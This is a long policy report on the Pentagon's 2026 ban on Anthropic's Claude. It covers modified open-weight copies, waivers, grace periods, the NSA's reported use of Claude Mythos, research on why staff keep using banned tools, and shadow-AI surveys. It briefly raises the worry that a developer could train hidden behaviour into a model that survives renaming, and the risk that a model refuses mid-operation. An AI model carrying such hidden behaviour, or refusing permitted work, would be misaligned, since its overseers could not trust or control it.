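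The phrase "substantial or essential component" would be hard to apply to AI. A language model is plainly essential to a chatbot, but it may not be essential to a logistics program that uses it only to write the summary at the top of a weekly report. The program sends the model the same confidential data whether or not the model counts as essential.

All of these rules depend on accurate product labels. In November 2019, federal prosecutors in New York charged Aventura Technologies, a Long Island security company, and seven current and former employees with selling Chinese-made surveillance equipment as American-made. Prosecutors said Aventura had taken in more than $88 million since late 2010, including over $20 million from federal contracts, and that its customers included the Army, Navy and Air Force.

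The charges were for fraud and illegal importing and did not depend on Section 889, whose first part had been in force for only three months. But the case shows the limit of relying on suppliers' statements, because a military buyer who asked Aventura where a camera came from would have received a false answer. An investigator can at least open a camera and look at the chips. A customer of an online AI service sees only the model's name on a screen, which the vendor can change by editing a line of text.

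### Does a ban cover a modified copy?

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so nobody outside the company can lawfully copy and alter them. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an American company can download one of these models, train it further, rename it and run it on American computers.

Several suppliers have built products on another company's model. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese government censorship. Perplexity was open about the model's origin. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model and acknowledged only afterwards that it had started from Kimi K2.5, made by Moonshot AI in Beijing.

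Even a well-known American brand can include models derived from Chinese ones. Stan reported that Sankar named Nvidia's Nemotron among the models the Pentagon now uses. Nemotron is a large family, and Nvidia describes one member, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, as a derivative of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sankar didn't say which Nemotron models the Pentagon uses, and nothing suggests that this is one of them. But a buyer who checks only the brand would not learn that a model was derived from Qwen.

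Whether a ban should cover a modified copy depends on the reason for the ban. If the concern is that users' data will reach China, running the copy on an American company's computers largely solves the problem. If the concern is that the developer trained hidden behavior into the model, that behavior will survive a new name and may survive further training. If the ban is meant to deprive the developer of money, it achieves little when the model's weights were already free.

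Whether a ban covers a modified copy depends on the ban's exact wording. The Air Force laboratory asked about products "provided by" Anthropic. If a ban on a Chinese developer used those words, it would probably miss a copy that an American company had altered and was running itself, because the American company provides that copy. The clause that Mayer Brown describes covers what a banned source "produced or provided", so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the original weights count. The Kaspersky law's wording, "developed or provided, in whole or in part", would very likely cover the copy.

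The broadest wording, which bans anything a company developed "in part," also creates problems. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, that it had trained further on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Such a ban on DeepSeek would cover these models, even though Meta trained the original weights. A similar ban on Anthropic, read just as strictly, might cover the workflows that Claude Code reportedly wrote for Maven, which are ordinary software and can keep running after Claude is removed from the network.

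## How do exemptions, grace periods and earlier purchases keep it in use?

An organization can allow a banned product to stay in use by exempting certain work, giving people months to finish removing it, or letting them keep what they have already bought. The product can then remain even if it isn't hidden inside other software and no employee disobeys the ban.

### Who may grant an exemption, and for what?

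In her memo of 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, reserved for herself the power to grant exemptions. According to CBS News, she would consider them only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". A unit requesting one had to send her a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk. She also wrote, according to The Star, that she would approve requests only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

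This test became harder to pass over time. In early March, Claude was the only model deployed on the Pentagon's classified networks, so almost every critical task there lacked an alternative. By September, most of the classified work had moved off Claude, and few units could still claim to have no alternative. The unit asking to keep Claude also knew best how well the alternatives did its work, so its claims must have been hard to check.

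Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told The Star that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests", because most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. But that difficulty did not meet Davies's test, which required the work to be mission-critical. Being unable to find every trace of Claude in payroll software, for example, would not qualify a contractor for an exemption. No public source shows how many requests were made or whether Davies approved any.

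President Trump created a second kind of waiver in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum orders national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. The order also covers subcontractors. It names no one, but Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* quotes Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying there was "absolutely no question" that it came from the Anthropic dispute.

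Section 889, the 2018 law against Huawei and other Chinese equipment makers, offers an older model for comparison.

| | Davies's memo (2026) | NSPM-11 (2026) | Section 889 (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may grant a waiver | Davies alone | The head of the agency | The head of the agency, once per applicant, or the director of national intelligence |
| Grounds | Critical work with no viable alternative | A relationship necessary for national security, such as operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence | From an agency head, a compelling need for more time; from the director, the national security interest |
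| What it requires | A risk mitigation plan | Risk mitigation, extra oversight and a written report to two White House advisers within 30 days | From an agency head, a full list of the equipment and a plan to phase it out, both sent to Congress |
| Time limit | None in the passages made public | One year | Two years after the ban took effect for agency heads; none fixed for the director |

The NSPM-11 test is easier to meet than Davies's because an agency doesn't have to show that it has no alternative. It can keep a company just to test that company's models. But the agency head has to report the waiver personally, and the waiver expires within a year. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the agency may then grant another, but if it may, the limit amounts to an annual review.

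Waivers can cover broad classes of purchases, as one did under Section 889. When the part of the law covering contractors' own equipment took effect in August 2020, the director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, gave the Pentagon a waiver until the end of September. The waiver let the department keep signing contracts with suppliers that had not yet checked their equipment.

Government agencies kept using drones from the Chinese company DJI under narrower exceptions. The Pentagon stopped buying and using commercial drones in May 2018 because of security concerns. Voice of America reported in 2019 that the Navy and the Air Force had bought DJI drones after the ban, under exemptions for urgent needs. In January 2020 the Interior Department grounded its fleet of about 800 drones, nearly all of them Chinese-made, but continued to fly them in emergencies such as wildfires. The American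 Security Drone Act of December 2023 barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, with similar exceptions for firefighting, search and rescue, and some military and security research.

### The NSA and Claude Mythos

The most disputed use of an Anthropic model during the ban involved Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access, arguing that the model's offensive abilities made a wider release too dangerous, and it named only 12 of them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, two anonymous sources said in the spring of 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, was using the model, and one of them said that other parts of the department were too. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

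Later accounts describe more aggressive uses. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the NSA was using Mythos in hacking operations and had about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. In August, a New York Times story, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), cited current and former officials who said the tests under way concerned highly protected foreign networks. NSA officials had also argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos.

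The NSA very likely used Mythos, since several outlets reported it over four months and neither the agency nor the company is known to have denied it. The details are less certain because they come from anonymous sources, who may have been the same people each time. The agency's deputy director spoke on the record in August but said only that the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, and did not name the companies taking part in the government's new testing program, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

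It's much less clear which rule allowed it. There are at least three candidates:

- **The grace period.** All these reports date from before the Pentagon's final deadline of 29 September. But a grace period normally lets people wind down what they already use, and the NSA took up a model that Anthropic had not yet announced when the ban began.
- **An exemption from Davies.** The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and could have applied for one. Nobody has reported that it did.
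- **A waiver under NSPM-11.** Breaking Defense linked the memorandum's waiver to the NSA's reported use of Mythos. The use began about two months before the memorandum, though, so this waiver can't have been the original permission.

ChinaTechNews describes the NSA as "still allowed" to use Anthropic's products but does not say who allowed it. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the same New York Times story, mentions permission to use Mythos experimentally. Such permission would fit the testing ground in NSPM-11, but a summary of the same story is not a second source. No exemption for the NSA has been publicly confirmed. It is also unclear whether the agency kept using Mythos after the deadline, and only use after that date would count as residual use.

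The permission, whatever its basis, was not guaranteed to last. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to another version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

The position was even less clear outside the Pentagon. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes one administration official as claiming that "All the intel agencies use Anthropic". When agencies asked whether they could use Mythos, the White House budget office said it was looking into it. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the White House had still given no clear answer weeks later. Whether an agency took this silence as permission would probably depend on how cautious or eager it was.

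### Why a grace period can invite delay

A grace period is meant to give people time to replace a banned product, but it also lets them wait to see whether the ban will last.

In March the chief information officer of a federal agency told Reuters of a plan to "slow-roll" the phase-out of Claude, according to Air Force Times. The officer was betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the six-month phase-out ended. Contractors were weighing whether to move quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly if the Pentagon reversed its decision.

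Neither plan necessarily breaks the rules. The officer can start late and still meet the deadline by hurrying, and a contractor can stop using the model while keeping its old prompts and settings on file. But a late start leaves no spare time if, for example, a security review takes longer than expected.

Waiting can be tempting because an agency's leaders might lift the ban before the work has to be done. Suppose that replacing Claude takes an agency 100 days of staff time if it starts at once and 120 if it leaves the work to the last moment. If the agency waits and its leaders lift the ban, it spends no staff time on the replacement. Waiting then takes less staff time on average whenever the chance of a reversal is more than one in six, because five sixths of 120 is 100. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the penalty for missing the deadline, which favors starting early, and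 the benefit of keeping a preferred tool for a few more months, which favors waiting.

In the spring of 2026, an estimate of one in six would not have seemed wild. A court had blocked part of the ban within a month. The White House was negotiating over Mythos, and an administration official told Axios that those talks were making progress while talks with the Pentagon were not. Vincent reported that as late as September, Emil Michael told an audience he expected the appeals court in Washington to rule in "the next month or two", so the ruling might have come after the Pentagon's deadline.

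Whether the unnamed officer's bet succeeded depends on the agency. If it was civilian, Judge Rita Lin's rulings removed the reason to drop Claude, and waiting avoided a lot of pointless work. If it was part of the Pentagon, the bet failed, because no agreement was reached and the appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

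Waiting worked out better for some defense contractors. In mid-July the Air Force warned many of the largest ones that they would put their Pentagon business at risk unless all their software for weapons and control systems was free of Anthropic's products by 1 September. Within a month it told the same companies that they could disregard the instruction for now, according to ChinaTechNews. Firms that had obeyed promptly had paid for work the Air Force no longer required, while those that had done nothing were no worse off. This will probably affect how both respond to the next such order.

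The evidence is too thin to show how common deliberate delay was. It consists of one officer's stated plan and a Pentagon technologist's remark that some staff were stalling because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Another official in the same Air Force Times story said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

### Access obtained before the ban

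People can also keep using a banned product through stockpiled access, meaning access that they obtained before the ban and that still works after it. Stockpiled access takes several forms, and some matter much more for AI than others.

An unexpired licence is the most familiar way for an earlier purchase to keep a banned product in use. When the US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, it let existing customers keep running their copies. But it barred the company from sending them updates after 29 September that year, and an antivirus program that isn't updated for new viruses soon loses most of its value. A licence for a model like Claude is easier to end, because each use requires a request to a server, and whoever runs the server can refuse it. No one has reported that an agency or contractor used an unexpired Claude licence after its deadline to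 stop.

Prepaid credit works in much the same way. A customer buys credit in advance from the developer or a cloud company and spends it on requests. If a ban stops only new purchases, a team with a large balance could keep using the system for months with no new invoice to alert the finance department. This gap is plausible, but there is no reported case of it for Claude.

A local copy is the most durable form of access. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 before an employer banned it can run it indefinitely on a suitable computer. Ordinary users of Claude could not download its weights. Copies of Claude were installed on classified networks, where the host is responsible for shutting them down, but no report describes one that stayed in service past the deadline.

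In Claude's case, there is evidence for only one form, the code and automations made with the tool. The evidence includes the Maven workflows and a report in Air Force Times, in which several people told Reuters that Pentagon staff had used Claude Code widely to write software. Code that doesn't call Claude keeps running after the model is removed, though most people would not call that using Claude. Still, staff who kept building during the grace period could leave the department with more code and automations made with Claude than it had when the ban began.

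Equipment is the most expensive kind of earlier purchase to give up, because somebody has to pay for the replacement. The drone act of 2023 gave agencies two years to stop flying the Chinese drones they already owned. Replacing telephone network equipment cost far more. In 2020 Congress told small American carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment and promised to reimburse them, then provided $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission, which runs the program, put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion, so it could pay carriers only about 40 cents on the dollar. In 2024 it told Congress that roughly 40% of them could not finish the removal without more money.

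In December 2024, Congress let the commission borrow the missing $3.08 billion, to be repaid from a sale of radio spectrum. The program was not fully funded until almost five years after the law passed, and the commission was still granting carriers extra time in 2025. Many carriers could keep using the old equipment openly and within the rules. They served rural areas, and removing it before they could afford replacements would have cut off their customers.

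### The case for exemptions

The same reasoning supports exemptions for AI. A ban that takes effect at once stops useful work along with the risky work, which can be dangerous in wartime. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. No replacement was ready, so analysts without Claude would have had to work more slowly or check less.

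A recently departed senior official said giving up Mythos would be "unilateral disarmament" for the NSA, according to ChinaTechNews. If rivals can use similar models to find flaws in American networks, an agency that refuses to look for those flaws leaves them for those rivals to exploit.

These are good arguments, but they tend to come from people who want to keep the tool, and outsiders can't check most of their claims. The Marine Corps chose to do without Claude in Maven, although its needs may have been less pressing than those of the forces fighting Iran. An exemption meant to give a unit time to replace Claude can also delay the replacement, because the unit has less reason to pay for an alternative while it can keep using Claude.

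Whether an exemption makes sense depends on what the ban is for. The Pentagon cited the risk that a model might refuse in the middle of an operation. That risk is small when Mythos scans the military's own networks, because a refusal would delay the scan without endangering anyone. In live hacking operations, a sudden refusal could do real damage. If the reports of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA are right, the agency was relying on the company's staff as well as its model for such operations.

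## Why do staff keep using tools they have been told to give up?

Many Pentagon staff and contractors did not want to lose Claude in the spring of 2026. According to Air Force Times, one IT contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's career IT people "hate this move" because they had finally made military users comfortable with AI. People who resent an order often obey it anyway, and researchers have several explanations for why others don't. The approved way of working may stop them doing their jobs, or they may have run out of patience with rules. They may not expect punishment, or they may have found a way to justify disobeying to themselves.

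Little of this research concerns bans on products that staff already used and liked. Most of it covers security policies, hospital procedures and software that employees brought in themselves, so applying it to AI bans takes some guesswork.

### When the approved way blocks the work

Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, defined a workaround as a deliberate change in how people work that gets them past an obstacle to a goal, whether their employer's or their own. In Alter's account, a person notices an obstacle, thinks of ways around it, compares their likely benefits, costs and risks, and then picks one or drops the idea. Monitoring affects this comparison by raising the risk of getting caught. People also need the know-how to think of a workaround and carry it out.

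A ban on an AI tool makes work harder for staff but doesn't change what they have to get done. An analyst who used Claude to summarize 200 reports by noon still has to summarize them by noon the day after the ban. If the analyst has a private account, they can easily use that instead.

In one case Alter collected, an international hotel chain limited email attachments to 2 or 4 megabytes and blocked social networks on its internal network. Sales and marketing staff needed larger attachments and social networks to reach customers, so some secretly used the faster networks reserved for guests. One marketing manager personally paid for a private connection and used it from home, with the tacit support of the manager's boss and the hotel's general manager. Bans usually rely on managers to enforce them, but the managers in this hotel put results ahead of the rule.

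Temporary workarounds can also become permanent. In a factory that Alter describes, engineers set up a manual procedure to deal with early problems with a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on the procedure and stopped the engineers from removing it, so the factory never got the machine's full precision.

The theory that staff weigh the risks of breaking a rule against the benefits is weak because it fits almost any behavior. Whether they break the rule or obey it, their choice can be explained by how they must have seen the risks and benefits. *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014), based on several case studies, supports the idea that staff weigh the two, but that doesn't show which way they will decide. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers had applied the term "workaround" to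 different kinds of behavior, which casts doubt on some of their theoretical conclusions.

### Nurses and barcodes

The best-known field study of workarounds was done in hospitals. Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcode on a medicine and then the one on the patient's wristband, so that a computer can check that the patient, drug, dose, time and route (by mouth or injection, for example) are correct.

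Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses used barcode medication systems at five hospitals. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff and managers, attended meetings and analyzed the systems' logs. They documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on their computer carts. Others scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them all on one cart.

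The causes were often mundane, such as smudged labels, flat batteries, weak wireless connections and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, but they also included emergencies. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medicines they charted.

These override rates probably understate the problem. They leave out nurses who scan a barcode taped to a cart instead of the patient's wristband, because the resulting log entry looks like a proper check. But some overrides may have been justified, for example when a patient needed a drug immediately and the scanner had failed.

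The study is good evidence that people bypass rules they may well agree with, since nurses don't want to give patients the wrong drug. It also suggests that fixing one obstacle will not do much when there are 30 others. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of qualitative studies, still found that poor fit between the technology and hospital routines could easily undermine its benefits. But the barcode rule required nurses to use a tool, while a ban requires staff to stop using one. Stopping doesn't depend on a working scanner or battery, so a ban may be easier to obey than the barcode rule if people have another way to do the job.

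### A limited supply of patience

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that people weigh the burden of following a rule against its benefits to themselves and their employer, and will accept only so much of that burden. They called this limit the compliance budget. Each rule uses up some of it, and once it is gone, people comply less.

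*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on the same work, points out that perceived burden matters more than measured burden, and that the burden builds up from one task to the next. A rule that takes ten seconds may therefore annoy someone more than a rule that takes a minute if it interrupts them at a bad time.

Under this explanation, whether staff obey a ban on an AI tool should depend partly on rules that have nothing to do with AI, a point Alter's theory doesn't emphasize. Staff who already deal with slow logins, locked-down laptops and long approval forms may ignore a ban that staff in another office would accept without complaint.

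The budget is a metaphor, though, and 17 interviews can't show how large it is or when it runs out. *Comply or die is dead* supports the general idea with a bigger set of interviews. It analyzed the reasons that 126 employees gave for breaking their organizations' policies and identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work. But both sets of interviews depend on what people said about their own motives, and it is more flattering to say that security got in the way of work than to admit to not making the effort.

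### Punishment and excuses

Deterrence theory assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. The expected loss depends on how likely and how severe punishment would be. Punishment may be formal, such as demotion or dismissal, or informal, such as the disapproval of colleagues.

Deterrence theory is one of the most used theories in information security research, but Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, describe its results as mixed. Culture may be one reason, since an earlier comparison they cite found that the likelihood of punishment influenced South Koreans more, while its severity influenced Americans more. Moral beliefs may be another reason, because someone who thinks a rule protects people may obey it even when nobody is watching, which deterrence theory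 does not obviously explain.

In 2010 Siponen and Vance, in *Neutralization*, offered a different reason why threats fail. They borrowed an idea from criminology, that people who break rules often still accept them in general and need a justification to avoid feeling guilty. Criminologists call these justifications neutralization techniques. An employee who keeps using a banned chatbot might think:

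- nobody was harmed (denial of injury);
- my boss wanted it done by Friday (denial of responsibility);
- my team was depending on me (appeal to higher loyalties);
- the people who wrote this rule don't understand the work (condemnation of the condemners);
- there was no other way to finish (defense of necessity).

Siponen and Vance gave employees short stories in which a character broke a security policy and asked how likely they were to do the same. Those who accepted justifications for breaking the policy were more likely to say they would. The study measured only what people said they would do in an imaginary situation, and it can't establish whether people find an excuse before deciding to break a rule or afterwards.

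Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021), in *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, tested whether excuses still matter when the penalty could end a career. They asked future auditors about a scenario in which an auditor altered records to hide a security problem. The threat of punishment made the participants less willing to do the same, but some still denied responsibility, for example by blaming pressure from a supervisor. The participants had not yet begun their careers, so the threat may have seemed less real to them than to working auditors. Still, the result fits the hotel case, where the marketing manager also had a boss's support.

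### Would a better official tool solve the problem?

If staff break rules because the approved tools are bad, better tools should help. Shadow IT research mostly supports this, with one exception.

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 studies and counted how many mentioned each cause of shadow IT. Shortcomings in official systems and poor alignment between the IT department and the rest of the business were mentioned most often, at 41% each. Employees' motivation and the behavior of their peers followed at 30%, and the slowness of the IT department at 21%. Only 12% mentioned a lack of restrictions.

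These percentages show how often researchers write about each cause, not how much shadow IT it produces. About half of the publications relied on interviews, and only five used experiments. Frustrated users are likely to complain to an interviewer about their official software whether or not it made them break a rule.

In one of the studies in the review, Haag and colleagues compared people who used shadow systems with people who didn't. The two groups considered the mandatory system equally useful, so the researchers concluded that improving it would probably not stop people from using the alternatives. Other research that Klotz and colleagues cover describes shadow IT users as more motivated and goal-oriented than their co-workers. Ambitious people may want every tool that gives them an edge, however good the official one is.

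Ignorance may explain some violations better than any of these theories. The review also cites a finding that 80% of employees who broke IT standards didn't know they were doing so. Someone who doesn't know about a rule needs no excuse for breaking it and can't be deterred by the penalty. Ignorance can hardly explain why people opened Claude by name after months of headlines, but it could easily explain why someone used a writing assistant that sent text to Claude in the background.

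Researchers have rarely compared the explanations. A related review, *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT*, examined 107 publications and found that 55 used no established theory, while the other 52 drew on 37 different theories.

How an organization responds to an unapproved system may also affect whether staff try again. Canale and Soulis cite a study of what happened to 27 shadow systems after they were discovered, based on interviews with business and IT staff at German and Swiss organizations. The organizations shut down four systems without a replacement, replaced eleven, and kept twelve. Of those twelve, four moved to the IT department and eight stayed with the business units that had created them.

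The systems that disappeared usually had both technical problems, such as outdated software, and human ones, such as dependence on a single employee who understood the system. The organizations discontinued only two of the eight systems in wide use. The interviewees chose cases they found memorable, so 12 in 27 is not a reliable estimate for other organizations. Still, an employee who has watched an unapproved tool become official has some reason to think it will happen again. Under a ban on a named supplier, however, the IT department can't make that supplier's tools official unless somebody grants an exemption.

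### What the Pentagon's experience supports

The explanations lead to different expectations about when people will keep using a banned tool.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Workarounds | Use falls when staff get a good replacement, or when they have no practical way around the ban |
| Compliance budget | Use rises as unrelated rules pile up |
| Deterrence | Use falls when detection becomes likelier or penalties harsher |
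| Neutralization | Use is higher among staff who can justify it to themselves |

The Pentagon had trouble with unapproved software long before it banned Claude. Its rules prohibit staff from handling nonpublic information on messaging services it doesn't control, except in narrow circumstances. After reports that Pete Hegseth had used the messaging app Signal for official business, two senators asked the department's inspector general to look into it. The inspector general's response included *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (December 2025), which summarized seven reports from 2021 to 2024.

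One of those reports covered the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some staff said they had used unauthorized video-conferencing applications and their own laptops, printers and phones because their parts of the department were not ready for so many people to work from home. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, describes a similar change elsewhere, with people going from using unapproved technology for convenience to using it to keep work going.

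Staff who say "We had no choice" may be describing a real obstacle or making a common excuse, so their statements alone aren't enough to tell a workaround from neutralization. But independent evidence supports their claim that the obstacle was real. The inspector general also concluded that some units were unprepared, and in 2025 the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer conceded that its current tools did not fully meet military commands' need to share unclassified messages securely with allies.

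Reminders weren't enough to stop Department of Defense (DoD) staff from using outside messaging services. Senior leaders sent several memos on information security between 2016 and 2023, and in 2023 both the defense secretary and the chief information officer repeated the ban on these services. The DoD Office of Inspector General wanted to add the subject to the annual cybersecurity training. The chief information officer's office called that redundant because another course already covered it. The inspector general replied that the training must be insufficient because staff had not consistently complied, but noncompliance doesn't prove that. More training would not have helped if people broke the rule because they lacked a working tool. It might have helped those who chose an outside service because it looked secure, since the policy forbids such services however secure they appear.

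Staff with a genuine need also had trouble getting permission. The policy allowed exceptions for critical needs when official tools were unavailable or impractical, but it did not explain how to apply for one. A 2023 memo created a procedure, but the March 2025 version of the policy left it out. The chief information officer's office agreed that this was confusing. Of the 48 recommendations in the seven reports, 22 were still open in September 2025, including two about giving staff the right equipment. The inspector general added a recommendation for approved tools with "a user-friendly interface".

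All this fits the workaround explanation well, but it doesn't show how common the violations were. The inspector general asked for a department-wide assessment to find out, but the officials responsible offered only a smaller one.

The Claude ban is a more direct test, though the evidence consists of a few interviews. The staff who went back to Excel in March were obeying the ban, but the official who described the change to Reuters called it wasteful. Air Force Times reported that Joe Saunders, the contractor who also warned about long recertification times, called it "a loss of productivity". Nobody has published a figure for the lost productivity. Another senior official acknowledged that developers were frustrated to lose Claude Code but said they should not rely on one tool.

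Alter's theory can explain why these people went back to Excel instead of turning to private accounts. Someone working on an isolated classified network can't reach a private Claude account from it, and copying the data out would be a serious offense. They had a strong motive for a workaround but no safe way to use one. Delay was safer, which may be why some staff stalled.

Some evidence also supports deterrence. The official who described the return to Excel thought staff were complying to protect their careers. That is one person's view of other people's motives, but it is plausible in an organization that can revoke a security clearance. It also suggests that staff obeyed without accepting the reason for the ban. Neutralization theory would predict that such staff are likely to use the banned tools where detection is unlikely, such as at home.

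The case of the official who paid for Claude privately supports this less clearly than it first seems to. The official compared 20 minutes at home with four hours on government systems. If that is even roughly right, following the rules adds three hours and 40 minutes per task, which would exhaust anyone's compliance budget. But Vincent reports that the official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and blamed the platform's limits. On GenAI.mil the official couldn't connect other programs to the model, build agents or use AI inside an email inbox.

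The gap probably has less to do with Claude than with what the official can do on a home computer. The official was still unhappy after GenAI.mil recently added ChatGPT and Grok, but either model might have saved as much time if used at home with the same freedom. The Pentagon could have had this problem without banning anything, and replacing Claude with an equally good model would not solve it. The official also gave no details of the task, so the twelvefold difference is only an impression.

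Pressure from managers to use AI can increase the temptation to use banned tools. Another official at the same conference told Vincent about an order requiring the official's own team to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The aim was to make people learn. But if the approved system is slow or limited, an order like that also gives staff a reason to use a different one and lets them blame their boss for it.

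Emil Michael's claim in September that Maven's users liked the replacements better than Claude suggests that staff don't always prefer the banned tool. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, since the replacements had improved in the six months between. Users may also have been comparing the new models with an older version of Claude. But users who missed Claude had little reason to tell Michael.

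The military evidence favors the workaround explanation and, to a lesser extent, deterrence. Staff broke rules when they lacked a working tool and had an easy alternative, as in the pandemic. They mostly seem to have obeyed when the alternative was dangerous to use, as on classified networks. The compliance budget and neutralization may be just as important, but testing them would require asking the same staff about their other rules and their reasons. No one has published such a survey of the Claude ban.

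### New models, unfamiliar mistakes

Staff may also have a sound reason to distrust even a good replacement. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. She expects people to keep checking for Claude's typical errors after the switch, and told Scientific American that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk" of automation bias early in the change.

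Switching to a more accurate model can let more errors through at first. In an invented example, Claude makes ten mistakes in a thousand summaries, and experienced users catch eight and miss two because they know where to look. A new model makes only six mistakes, but in places they aren't used to checking, so they catch two and miss four, twice as many as before. The effect should shrink as people learn where the new model tends to make mistakes.

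Nobody has publicly reported an error of this kind at the Pentagon, and Kahn was giving an expert's warning before the change happened. She also said that Claude was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon. The more likely danger is that an officer will believe a wrong detail in a summary.

The same effect can distort how users judge the two tools. They are used to the old model's mistakes and hardly notice them, but the new model's mistakes surprise them, so they may report that the replacement is worse when it is only unfamiliar. This could explain some of the complaints about Grok in March, although giving different answers to the same question is a real fault in a tool for intelligence work.

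## How common is banned AI use at work, and how good are the figures?

The evidence on how Pentagon staff reacted to losing Claude comes from a few interviews. Surveys of other workplaces have reached thousands of employees, but they mostly ask about unapproved AI in general. In the largest, only 6% of employees said their employer had banned generative AI.

### What the surveys asked

For that survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the academics Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues asked people in 47 countries about AI in their private lives and at work. Most newer figures come from technology companies. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) presents a survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT systems. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) covers a survey by the security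 company BlackFog, HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers one by the computer maker Lenovo, and Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* covers one by the IT company TrustedTech.

| Source | Sponsor | Who answered, and when | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | KPMG and the University of Melbourne | 48,340 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025; the result is for employees who use AI | How often they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" at work | 44% at least rarely |
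| Janke | PagerDuty | 1,250 office professionals outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million in four countries, April 2026 | Having used AI at work while believing that company policy did not permit it | 66% |
| IT Brief New Zealand | BlackFog | 2,000 employees of UK and US companies with more than 500 staff, published January 2026 | Using AI tools that the employer has not approved | 49% |
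| HCAMag | Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of organizations with at least 1,000 workers in 12 countries, December 2025 to January 2026 | Using AI outside the oversight of the IT department | Between a fifth and a third |
| Help Net Security | TrustedTech | US and UK employees, 2026 | Using shadow AI | 65% of decision-makers, 31% of other staff |

The articles on the four company surveys paraphrase the questions, so the original wording may explain some of the differences.

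### Why the results differ

"Unapproved" is a broader term than "not permitted", which is broader than "banned". PagerDuty's figure for forbidden tools is 17 points higher than BlackFog's for unapproved ones, although it should be lower, since anyone who uses a forbidden tool is also using an unapproved one.

The two figures may differ partly because PagerDuty counted people who had ever broken the rule, while BlackFog reported current use. PagerDuty's 66% may also exclude people who have never used AI, since Janke describes it once as a share of office professionals and once as a share of workers who have used AI. If 90% of the sample had used AI, 66% of those users would be 59% of the sample.

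Another PagerDuty result is a reason to be cautious about the 66%. Among employees who had used AI outside company policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as warnings or disciplinary action. If both figures are right, large companies have formally warned or disciplined almost a third of their office staff over AI. That is hard to believe, and some respondents probably had something milder in mind when they answered one of the questions.

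The Melbourne figure of 44% includes 13% who said they had broken policy "rarely", which leaves 31% who did so sometimes or more often. It also excludes employees who never use AI at work, about 27% of the total, so the 44% is about 32% of all employees. And someone can break a policy without using a banned tool, for example by pasting a client's details into an approved chatbot.

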